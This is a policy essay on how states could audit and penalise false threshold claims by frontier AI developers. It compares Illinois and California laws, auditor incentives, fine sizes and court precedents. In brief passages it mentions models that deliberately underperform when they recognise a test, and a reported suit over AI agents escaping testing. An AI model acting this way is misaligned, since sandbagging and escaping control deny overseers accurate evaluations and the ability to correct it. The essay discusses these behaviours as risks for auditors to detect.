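California does not require anyone to check what developers report under SB 53. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the state will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions, and so may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The group cites a report on frontier AI commissioned by Governor Newsom, which called for independent verification of AI companies' claims and pointed to the tobacco industry as proof that companies can distort what the public believes despite the evidence.

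The annual audits that legislators dropped from SB 53 would have provided it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had added them on the recommendation of the same experts, with a start date of 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, predicted that audit provisions could return under California's next governor.

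### What laws and pledges now require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires anything similar. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, those two states only require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

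The Illinois auditor has to judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act that contains its main duties, which cover the frontier AI framework, the transparency reports and the confidential summaries about internal use. The section also prohibits false and misleading statements in terms that closely match California's, so an auditor who does the job properly will have to assess whether the developer's threshold claims were true. A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

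The Act also lets developers comply with a future federal standard instead of the Illinois one, but only if the federal standard requires independent audits that are at least as strict.

Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026 that regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to hire one. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers have one reason to use them voluntarily, which is that a court may consider an audit done to the state's standards if someone later sues over harm from an AI system, although the audit does not settle the case. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's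 office, describes the framework as the first in the nation.

The second bill creates a public register of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 anyone must register before selling an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law. MLex (2026) describes the two laws as a first step towards audit requirements, which seems right. They also address the argument that delayed SB 53's audits, because by 2029 California should have a list of auditors and standards for judging them.

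At the federal level, companies have only made promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord provides for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Earlier that month, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed his company to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who test from inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this.

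In these documents, "audit" refers to very different arrangements. How well each one deters false claims depends on how it affects the chance that someone examines a claim (p), the chance of catching a false one (d) and the chance of condemning a true one (e).

### What the auditor checks

The cheapest useful audit compares a system card with the developer's own records. It can reveal an invented score, a bad result the developer left out, or a memo in which the safety team reached the opposite conclusion. It also keeps e low, because a mismatch between a log and a published number is easy to establish. But it can't find anything the developer never wrote down.

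An auditor can also check whether the developer followed its framework, but vague wording makes this check less accurate. If the framework promises only "appropriate testing", a lenient auditor will approve almost anything, which lowers d. A strict auditor may fault the developer for breaking a rule it could not have known about, which raises e.

Rerunning some of the tests gives the auditor independent evidence. Suppose a developer reports 40 results and four of them are false. An auditor who reruns five tests at random has a 43% chance of checking at least one false result, and rerunning ten raises that to 70%. But if only one result is false, ten reruns have a 25% chance of including it. A developer that wants to hide a dangerous ability may need to falsify only the one result that would put its model over the threshold. The auditor should therefore always rerun the tests that the conclusion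 depends on, and choose at random among the rest.

Reruns create some false alarms because models don't give the same answers every time. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, its second run on a 100-question test will beat its first by more than five percentage points over a fifth of the time. An auditor who treated that gap as proof of lying would accuse many honest developers. With 1,000 questions, the same gap would appear by chance only about once in 80 reruns. Longer tests or repeated runs are an inexpensive way to lower e.

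The auditor also needs to know that it has the right model. When a developer makes a threshold claim, it could give the regulator a cryptographic hash of the model, a short code calculated from the model file that changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor could later recalculate the hash from the model it receives and check that the two match. The hash would reveal nothing about how the model works, and the check would prevent the developer from handing over a weaker version. The hash would have to cover the test settings too, since a developer can weaken a model by changing its instructions or adding filters.

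Models that the developer never mentioned are harder to find. An auditor who starts from the developer's list of models can confirm that each one exists, but will not learn what is missing. Financial auditors look for unrecorded debts by starting from other evidence, such as suppliers' invoices and payments made after year-end. An AI auditor could start from the developer's total computing use. If its data centres delivered 100 units of computing in a quarter, and the models on its list account for 70, the auditor can ask what used the other 30. The answer may be ordinary research, but a large unreported training run would be hard to hide in these figures.

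A Danish experiment suggests that outside records like these matter a great deal. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) worked with Denmark's tax authority, which thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers and left the other half unaudited. Employers and banks report most Danish income directly to the authority, and taxpayers had failed to declare only about 0.3% of that income. They had failed to declare about 42% of the income that only the taxpayer reports. The researchers conclude that most Danes comply because they are unable to cheat, whether or not they are willing to.

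Threshold claims are almost entirely of the second kind, since no employer or bank tells the state what a model can do. A regulator could create some outside reports by having cloud companies report how much computing power a developer rents, which would help it find unreported models, and by having external testers send their results to the state and the developer at the same time. But test results would be less certain than the bank reports used in Denmark. A bank knows exactly how much interest it paid, whereas a tester with brief access to a model can only give an estimate, and two competent testers may disagree.

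### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the Illinois law, developers choose their own auditors and pay them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows what can go wrong. Gujarat requires many polluting factories to submit an annual environmental audit from a private firm, and the factories traditionally picked and paid the firm themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, divided 473 factories at random into two groups for two years. One group kept the old system. For the other, the researchers and the state's pollution regulator changed several things at once:

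- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just low enough for the factory to pass. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report that a factory met a limit when it did not. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones made most of the cuts.

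Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so at least part of the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors. But the researchers changed several things together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much random assignment or back-checks would achieve without the other.

The old auditors' figures imply a d of at most 12%, since they reported violations at 7% of factories when 59% were violating. If an AI auditor did no better, the minimum penalty for a false claim worth $200 million would be about $1.7 billion, even if the auditor examined every claim. If a similar reform cut the share of false claims the auditor missed by 80%, the auditor would catch about 82% of them, and the minimum penalty would fall to about $240 million. AI audits may not respond in the same way, but a reform of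 this kind could plausibly do as much to deter false claims as a sevenfold increase in the fine.

AI audits would meet some of the conditions that made the reform work. The state can collect the money, and Illinois already has a way to do so, because its Act charges large developers for the cost of administering the law. Back-checks should in one respect be easier for AI than for factories, whose emissions change from day to day. A stored model stays the same, so a second auditor can test exactly what the first one tested.

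AI regulation lacks other conditions that Gujarat had. Particulates have a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, whereas a developer's threshold may depend on whether a model gives "significant" help. Gujarat also had a large pool of audit firms and independent engineering colleges to check them. Few organisations can competently test a frontier model for weapons risks, and many of their staff have worked for a developer or may want to. Even with only four qualified auditors, assigning one at random would still be worthwhile, because the developer could not replace an auditor that gave it bad news.

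| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | A random draw | The developer |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund | The developer |
| How pay is set | By negotiation | Fixed fee, later with a bonus for accuracy | By negotiation, but it cannot depend on the result |
| Who rechecks the auditor's work | No routine check | Independent engineers | No routine check |

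The Illinois General Assembly included some protections. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The lead auditor must sign the report, which has to list everyone who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest. These rules prevent an obvious bribe, such as a bonus for a favourable report, but every auditor will know that the developer can still hire someone else next year.

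California's rules have similar gaps. AB 1405 bars auditors from checking their own work, and anyone who had an important role at the developer in the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version's restriction applies only while the person is taking part in the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and discuss a job with the company a few days later. Licensed accountants are exempt from these rules if they follow their own profession's standards.

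An unpaid auditor, as METR was when it examined Claude Opus 5.5, does not depend on the developer's fees, but it still depends on the developer for access. Unpaid work also probably could not sustain annual audits of every large developer.

Penalties for auditors would also help, and the truthful reporting condition applies to them too. Suppose an auditor would lose a client worth $5 million a year by exposing a false claim. If the state back-checks one audit in ten and always detects a failure to expose such a claim, the auditor must stand to lose at least $50 million for honesty to be in its financial interest. If losing its registration would cost it only $20 million, the state would have to back-check one audit in four. In Illinois, the Act's civil penalties apply to developers and not to auditors. California can remove a dishonest auditor from its register and refer the case to the Attorney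 General, and SB 813 directs the Government Operations Agency to consider suspending verification organizations that make material misrepresentations. These measures will do little to deter auditors unless someone repeats part of their work.

### How often, and with how much warning

Tax offices audit at random because they have millions of taxpayers and can examine only a few of them. Large frontier developers are few enough that a state can audit all of them every year, as Illinois will.

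The probability of an audit, p, may be much lower for an individual claim. Suppose a developer makes 12 threshold claims in a year, counting every model and every type of risk, and its auditor has time to re-examine three. If the auditor picks them at random, p is 25% for each claim. If the auditor always picks the claims about the most famous models, p is 100% for those three and zero for the other nine, which the developer can safely lie about. So even when every company has a scheduled audit, the auditor needs to pick claims at random. The auditor might make claims that a model is below a threshold more likely to be picked, since those claims save developers money.

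The Danish researchers also tested how people react to a known chance of an audit by sending letters to randomly chosen taxpayers the following year. Some letters warned people that the tax authority would certainly audit them, and others told people that it would audit half of their group. Both kinds led people to declare more of the income that only they could report, and the warning of certain audit had the larger effect. Neither changed the amounts declared for income that employers and banks had already reported. A regulator should therefore announce how many claims its auditors will examine, but keep secret which ones.

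Telling a developer in advance which test the auditor will rerun is riskier. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognized an official emissions test and reduced pollution during the test. A developer that knew the auditor's questions could similarly train its model to do badly on them. Surprise matters less for old records, as long as the developer has to keep them and cannot alter them before the auditor arrives.

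An annual audit can also come too late. An auditor who visited Anthropic in August 2027 would check claims about Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 after customers had used both models for most of a year. The Illinois Act requires developers to hire an auditor every year but doesn't set a deadline for finishing the work. A late finding can still lead to a penalty, so it deters lying, but it doesn't help anyone the model has already harmed. Regulators could reserve part of each auditor's time for quick checks soon after a major release.

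### Access to models, records and staff

An auditor who sees only what the developer selects will mostly confirm what the developer says. Illinois gives auditors access to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. That should let them read test logs and internal assessments. The Act does not mention access to the model itself or interviews with staff, and a developer could argue that "materials" covers neither. Legislators could easily prevent that dispute by naming both.

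Access to the model is most useful when the auditor can switch off the safeguards and has time to learn how to get the best out of it. METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5, which may be enough to run standard tests but not to match a developer's team that has worked with the model for months. Interviews affect both kinds of error. A tester may admit that the team stopped testing when the scores began to rise, which raises d, or explain that a suspicious gap in the logs came from a failed server, which lowers e.

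Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. The files of a frontier model are worth billions of dollars, and detailed results from a weapons test could help someone build a weapon. Illinois allows developers to make auditors work on their premises and to restrict what they copy, note down or take away. Requiring on-site work seems reasonable, but restricting notes is more troubling, because an auditor who can't keep evidence will struggle to defend a disputed finding. AB 1405 requires registered auditors to keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years, so a developer's restrictions could prevent an auditor from satisfying both states with a single audit. A secure archive controlled by the state would preserve the evidence and protect sensitive information.

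Embedded evaluators could have better access than any visiting auditor, and might notice an unreleased model or a near miss that never left the company's network. But they risk coming to see their hosts as colleagues. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants, but it employs them itself and limits how long they stay at one site. An evaluator whom the developer invited, and could ask to leave, is in a weaker position. Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges would be worth much more if the evaluators could report a concern to the state without the company's permission.

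### Who sees the result

An audit deters lying only if somebody who can impose a penalty learns what the auditor found. In Illinois, the auditor's report goes to the developer first. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act lets the developer keep its redactions even then.

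Redaction is the weakest part of the Illinois law. Suppose an auditor catches 80% of the false claims it examines, but redactions hide half of these findings from the state. Then d falls from 80% to 40%, and the minimum penalty needed to deter a false claim doubles. Illinois allows redactions on the same grounds as California, including public safety, which might justify removing evidence that a model can help make a weapon. However, the Act exempts unredacted audit reports from the state's public records law, so the Attorney General could hold the full version without having to release it on request.

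AB 1405 has a similar weakness, since it requires the auditor to give its report to the company but not to the state. It does make auditors describe the limits of their work, including anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess and any important gaps in their evidence or access. This would be valuable to a regulator, because a clean report means much less if the auditor never had access to the model with its safeguards off.

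Under a better arrangement, the auditor would send the complete report to the Attorney General and the developer on the same day, and publish a shorter version later. The developer should have a chance to reply before anyone fines it, because even a good auditor will sometimes misread a log. But the developer should not be able to edit the auditor's conclusions. Shared editing, which METR accepted for its summary on Opus 5.5, may be fine for voluntary research, but readers of an audit need to know which words are the auditor's own.

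### Should private regulators compete?

The easiest way to stop developers from choosing lenient auditors would be for the government to do all the audits itself, but critics usually object that governments can't hire enough experts or change their methods as quickly as the technology changes. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed an alternative in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would supervise them and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

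Competition among private regulators could improve audits. A regulator that invented a more accurate test could sell it to several developers. Private regulators could also pay their scientists more than a government can. SB 813 resembles the first half of the proposal, since California will designate expert verifiers, but no developer has to use them.

Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Gujarat's audit firms also competed with one another, and a factory that wanted a reading just below the limit could evidently get one. Clark and Hadfield rely on the government to prevent this by checking whether the regulators achieve the required outcomes. Such checks are practical for common problems, such as faulty products or minor accidents, but much less so for catastrophes, because a careless regulator might go decades without one.

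How the government pays private regulators also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a model from evolutionary game theory, in which companies and regulators gradually copy whichever strategies are paying best. Under a bounty scheme, regulators earn a reward only for catching unsafe behaviour. If they work hard, companies behave, and there are few bounties left to earn. Regulators then have less reason to invest in better methods, and companies can become careless again. The paper recommends "vigilant incentives", under which the government rewards regulators unless it discovers that they missed something they should have caught.

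This suits threshold claims better, where a well-designed system should produce very few lies to catch. But it works only if the government can discover what the private regulators missed, so it would need a small team of its own to repeat some of their audits. The theory and the Gujarat experiment both suggest that private auditors can be useful if somebody checks them. The model is highly simplified, and the experiment's back-checkers had an easier job than AI testers would. Still, a state that can afford only a few experts would probably learn more if they repeated randomly chosen audits than if they read every system card.

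The most promising combination for a state like Illinois would keep private auditors but not let developers choose them. The state would draw an auditor at random from a register, pay it from fees charged to all large developers, and have a public team repeat part of the audit. A developer could object to an auditor because of a real conflict of interest, for instance if the auditor also worked for a close competitor.

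### When the developer designed the tests

An auditor can confirm that a developer ran its own tests correctly without learning whether the tests were any good. With the logs, an auditor could check Opus 5.5's score on Anthropic's test of AI research in an afternoon, but could not tell whether Anthropic had chosen the right threshold. Illinois auditors will face the same limit because Illinois, like California, lets developers set their own thresholds. A company with weak thresholds could follow its framework perfectly and receive a clean report.

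Developers could exploit this. Suppose auditors catch 90% of the claims that a developer's own records contradict, but only 10% of those that a better test would disprove. If false claims are split evenly between the two kinds, d is 50%. A developer that understands the audit will avoid creating incriminating records and run weak tests instead. Once every dishonest developer does this, d falls to 10%. If auditors check one claim in four, the minimum penalty for a lie worth $200 million rises from $1.6 billion to $8 billion, even though the auditors work as hard as before.

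Even an honest developer can miss a dangerous ability. Its testers may give the model poor instructions or too little time, and some models may deliberately do worse when they recognize a test. Rerunning the test in the same way would repeat the mistake.

Auditors therefore need some tests of their own that developers have not seen. A model trained to fail the published questions would be less likely to fail new ones on the same subject. Auditors should also be free to improve the developer's methods, for example by giving the model better tools or more attempts. This would raise d, but it could also raise e, because an auditor's test may be easier than the real task and make a harmless model look dangerous. A high score on a new test should lead to further investigation before anyone treats it as proof of a false claim.

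Tests with human participants are the hardest to repeat. A developer might recruit 60 biology graduates and follow them for several weeks to find out how much a model helps them plan dangerous work. An auditor who arrives afterwards can read the data but can't see how the participants were chosen or how much help they received, and repeating the trial could cost millions of dollars. It would be cheaper for the auditor to approve the design before the trial begins and send someone to watch it.

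## Setting the size of the penalty

Even an auditor who catches every lie deters very little if the fine is a minor business expense for the developer. In the running example, a developer gains $200 million from a false threshold claim and has a 20% chance of being penalized, so the penalty has to reach $1 billion to deter the claim. No American state's AI safety law allows a penalty close to that for a single violation.

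### What the legal maximums can deter

SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million partly to satisfy opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. California's much older Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, and LegalFix's *Section 17206* (2019) gives its maximum as $2,500 per violation. The Attorney General could use both laws against the same false claim.

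New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 both allow penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU AI Act instead ties fines to company turnover. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 99 sets a limit of 1% or €7.5 million for companies that give misleading information to national authorities or to the bodies that certify AI products.

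The table applies the truthful reporting condition to each maximum, assuming a developer with a turnover of $40 billion.

| Law | Maximum fine | Largest gain it deters if detection is certain | Largest gain it deters at a 20% chance of detection | Violations needed to deter a $200 million lie if detection is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | $200,000 | 200 |
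| Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | $2,500 | $500 | 80,000 |
| RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million | $200,000 | 68 |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of turnover ($1.2 billion) | $1.2 billion | $240 million | 1 |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | 1% of turnover ($400 million) | $400 million | $80 million | 1 |

A company with a turnover of $40 billion takes in $1 million every 13 minutes. The earlier maximum of $10 million would not have changed much, because even if detection were certain, the state would have had to fine the developer for 20 violations to match a $200 million gain. Only Article 101 deters the lie in the running example at realistic odds of detection, but its rule on misleading information covers only answers to the Commission's requests.

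### What a few weeks' delay is worth

The $200 million figure is an assumption. Developers don't normally publish what a delay costs them, but a regulator can roughly estimate it from revenue. A developer with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in about $770 million a week. If a new model would raise that by 5%, each week of delay costs about $38 million in sales, and five weeks about $190 million.

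Both numbers could easily be different. A minor upgrade might add 1% to revenue and need only two weeks of extra safeguards, while a model that clearly beats its rivals might add 20% and need eight weeks.

| Extra revenue from the model | Delay avoided | Gain from the lie | Penalty needed at a 20% chance of detection | Share of a $40 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 weeks | $15 million | $77 million | 0.2% |
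| 5% | 5 weeks | $190 million | $960 million | 2.4% |
| 20% | 8 weeks | $1.2 billion | $6.2 billion | 15% |

SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is too small in every row. Article 101's maximum is large enough in the first two rows but not in the third, where a developer would be most tempted to lie.

These estimates leave out several factors. Running a model costs money, so lost profit is smaller than lost revenue, and some customers will just buy a few weeks later. But a customer who moves to a competitor during the delay may stay there for years, and a developer about to raise money or sell shares could lose far more from an awkward announcement than from lost sales. I therefore think the middle row is plausible for a large developer, but the loss could be higher.

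### How courts count violations

When a law sets its fine per violation, the total can depend more on how a court counts than on the maximum for each one. SB 53 does not define "violation", as the text in AGORA shows. Suppose that a developer puts a false threshold claim in a system card, a blog post and a summary for the state. The system card stays online for 200 days, and 100,000 people open it. A court could count documents, days or readers:

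| Unit | Violations | Maximum under SB 53 | Maximum under the Unfair Competition Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 3 | $3 million | $7,500 |
| Day online | 200 | $200 million | $500,000 |
| Reader | 100,000 | $100 billion | $250 million |

SB 53 penalizes a developer that "makes a statement", which best fits counting violations by document. A court is very unlikely to fine a company $100 billion for one web page. But under the Unfair Competition Law, counting readers gives a total at least comparable to the gain. That law could therefore be more dangerous for a developer than SB 53, even though its maximum penalty per violation is far smaller.

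California's courts have counted violations of that law in different ways. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the state's Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who heard misrepresentations, however many that person heard. On that approach, a developer that told one official five lies in a meeting might have committed only one violation. In *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), an appeal court upheld a fine of about $6.8 million, which the trial judge had calculated by the day, for misleading price comparisons on a shopping website. System cards are also published online, so this may be the closer precedent. At $2,500 a day, the maximum fine for a false system card would take 219 years to reach $200 million.

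The largest totals come from counting each communication as a separate violation. Justia's *California v. Johnson & Johnson* describes a case in which the company's instructions and marketing misstated or left out the health risks of its surgical mesh. The trial court found 153,351 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law, a companion statute with the same $2,500 maximum per violation. It set the penalty at half the maximum, $1,250 per violation, for a total of nearly $344 million.

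Johnson & Johnson argued on appeal that the court was wrong to count every one-on-one conversation between a sales representative and a doctor, according to NAAG's *February Consumer Protection Article of the Month*. A group of business organizations supported the company in the *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, arguing that when advertising is a process, courts should count the consumers it targeted, not the communications. Under that approach, misleading the same doctor ten times would be one violation instead of ten.

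The appeal court struck out only $42 million, because the state had not produced evidence of what the representatives said in those conversations (Mealey's *Panel strikes $42M from nearly $344M verdict against J&J*, 2022). At $1,250 each, that is about 33,600 violations. The company asked the US Supreme Court to review the remaining $302 million, arguing that the penalty violated its right to due process (Bloomberg Law's *J&J Seeks SCOTUS Review of $302 Million Fine in Pelvic Mesh Case*, 2022). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

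Johnson & Johnson's $302 million fine exceeds the gain in the running example, so the Unfair Competition Law can produce a serious penalty. But at a 20% chance of detection, a fine of that size deters only lies worth up to about $60 million. The state also needed evidence of many thousands of separate communications, which would exist if a developer sent its threshold claims to customers one by one but not if it published a single system card.

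The total penalty in California's suit against OpenAI over AI agents that escaped from testing could vary widely depending on how the court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports, and it names two OpenAI entities. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times. If a court treated 80 of those incidents as one violation each by both entities, the maximum would be $400,000. If it instead counted each person who had read misleading assurances, 80,000 readers would bring the maximum to $400 million. That is fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users, who number more than 900 million according to *California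 sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026).

A law can specify in advance how violations are counted. Public.Law's *Financial Code section 5310* reproduces a California penalty for certain financial offences that also starts at $1 million. For a continuing violation, the maximum rises to $1 million a day, up to a total of $5 million. SB 53 has no such rule, which lets judges adapt the fine to the case. But it also keeps a developer from working out beforehand what a lie would cost, and an optimistic developer will assume the lowest count.

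### Sanctions other than fines

Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court can issue an injunction as well as a fine. The injunction might require the developer to correct its claim, let an outsider monitor its tests, or stop offering a model until it has repeated the tests. A five-week suspension would cost the developer in the middle row of the delay table as much as the developer gained by lying. A suspension punishes a developer more when the model is more valuable, without anyone having to estimate the value.

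The fine for disobeying an injunction is small, however. Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023) lists a fine of up to $6,000 per violation for an intentional breach, with each day of continuing conduct counted separately. A developer earning an extra $38 million a week from its model would face a maximum fine of $42,000 for seven days of disobedience. Judges can also punish disobedience as contempt of court, and few large companies would openly defy an order, but the statutory fine alone would not stop them.

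Disgorgement takes away the profit from wrongdoing. Since January 2024, California courts have been able to order it in the Attorney General's unfair competition and false advertising cases, under *Government Code section 12527.6* (Public.Law). They must take into account any penalties and repayments already ordered. The money goes to victims in other cases where the wrongdoer cannot pay, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1366 (Maienschein)*.

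Disgorgement works well only when detection is likely. Suppose a court takes back the full $200 million and adds SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million. With a 20% chance of detection, the developer gains $200 million and expects to lose about $40 million. Honesty would pay better only if the chance of detection were at least 99.5%. A court would also have to decide how much of the developer's revenue came from the false claim, and the developer would argue that customers bought the model because it was good.

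Customers can impose a much larger loss. *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards For Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* (Jones Day, 2025) suggests that companies using frontier models consider reviewing their suppliers and requiring them by contract to hand over their transparency reports and frameworks. A contract could also let the customer end the agreement if a court finds one of those documents false. If a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion lost 2% of it this way, the loss would be $800 million a year, or 800 times SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. But customers with few alternatives may stay, and some would not mind that a model was more capable than its developer had admitted.

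Evidence on reputation supports the same conclusion. Armour, Mayer and Polo, in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), studied how share prices reacted when British regulators announced that they had penalized a financial firm. On average, the firm's market value fell by the fine plus almost nine times that amount. The share price fell only when the firm had wronged its own customers or investors, and if anything rose slightly when the victims were third parties.

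A false threshold claim mostly endangers third parties, so a state should not count on the market to punish the developer. The exception may be a developer whose business depends on a reputation for safety, since banks and hospitals that chose it for its honesty would have their own reason to leave.

Personal liability penalizes the people who decide what the company says. SB 53 fines the company, so much of the cost falls on shareholders who knew nothing about the claim. An executive whose $10 million bonus depends on a launch date might accept a risk that the company as a whole should not. At a 20% chance of detection, a personal penalty would have to be $50 million to offset the bonus, which is more than many executives could pay. A ban from running an AI company would be more practical, because an employer can reimburse an executive's fine but can't serve the ban for them.

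The Unfair Competition Law applies to "any person", so a state could use it against executives as well as companies. Florida is trying something similar under its own laws. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, and the Florida Attorney General's complaint asks the court to hold Altman personally liable for harm to Floridians. The case concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users, not threshold claims, but if the court ruled against Altman, other executives would learn that they, as well as their companies, may have to pay.

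Personal penalties also have a drawback. A head of safety who could lose their career over a wrong judgement may refuse to sign anything, or may hire lawyers to write the statement. Personal penalties should therefore apply only to people who knew that the claim was false or deliberately avoided finding out.

### Why penalties cannot simply rise

Raising a penalty above what the offender can pay adds no deterrence. In California consumer cases, companies that courts have ordered to pay millions sometimes close or declare bankruptcy, according to KQED's *California Beefs Up Protections Against False Advertising, Unfair Competition*.

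Fines based on turnover avoid bankrupting small companies, but they can be far too low for a young one. A start-up with $500 million in turnover and a promising model might be about to raise $10 billion from investors. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $15 million, which at a 20% chance of detection deters lies worth up to $3 million. The start-up could gain hundreds of times that by hiding an alarming test result until the investors had paid. For such a company, a fine based on its valuation or on the money it raised would be closer to the gain.

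The Eighth Amendment also limits penalties by forbidding excessive fines, and the leading case concerns a reporting offence. Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the United States with $357,144 in cash without declaring it. The money was lawful, and he was taking it abroad to repay a debt. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court held that making him forfeit all of it would be grossly disproportional to the offence. It pointed out that if nobody had caught him, the government would have lost only the information that the cash had left the country.

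A developer facing a $1 billion fine would cite this case and say that it, too, had only deprived the government of information. The state could persuasively reply that a report of lawful cash protects nobody in particular, whereas a threshold claim determines which safeguards apply to a model that could contribute to mass deaths. The developer also made $200 million by staying silent, and a court could treat that gain as a measure of the offence's seriousness.

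California's Supreme Court weighs four factors when a company challenges a fine as excessive: how blameworthy the company was, how the fine compares with the harm, what similar laws impose, and whether the company can pay. The third factor could make it harder for a state to defend a larger fine than other states impose, because most American AI safety laws now cap fines at $1 million or $3 million. The best example of a larger fine would be Article 101 of the EU AI Act.

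Courts may also be reluctant to impose severe penalties. Bindler and Hjalmarsson, in *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts* (2018), studied records from London's Old Bailey court between 1715 and 1900, when Parliament abolished the death penalty for one offence after another. Once an offence no longer carried the death penalty, juries generally became harsher towards people accused of it. They had apparently been letting some defendants off to save them from hanging.

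The same reluctance could make a larger penalty less of a deterrent to false threshold claims. Suppose the penalty is $1 billion and courts impose it for 80% of the false claims that auditors examine. The state then raises the penalty to $4 billion, and judges become so cautious that they impose it for only 15%. If auditors examine one claim in four, the expected penalty for a false claim falls from $200 million to $150 million.

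I doubt the effect would be this strong for companies. A false system card doesn't carry the death penalty, and in the Johnson & Johnson case a judge decided without a jury. A judge who can choose any amount up to the maximum can also avoid an unfair result without acquitting the defendant. This is a reason to set high maximums and avoid high minimums.

### Whether fines change behaviour in practice

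There is no field evidence yet on fines for false threshold claims. The closest evidence comes from pollution regulation, where factories also measure and report their own conduct. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. They found that one additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of this drop came from mills that had not been fined, which reacted almost as strongly as the one that had. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

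The mills evidently learned about the regulator from seeing it punish a neighbour, and raised their estimate of p in the truthful reporting condition. An AI regulator could hope for the same effect, since the few frontier developers watch one another closely and would all study the first penalty. A state that never fines anyone may therefore lose deterrence worth more than the legal fees it saves.

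The comparison is imperfect because a mill has a numerical limit for each pollutant and can usually reduce its discharges by spending money on equipment it already understands. The violation rates also came from the mills' own reports, so part of the improvement could in principle be due to less honest reporting, which a law on threshold claims has to prevent.

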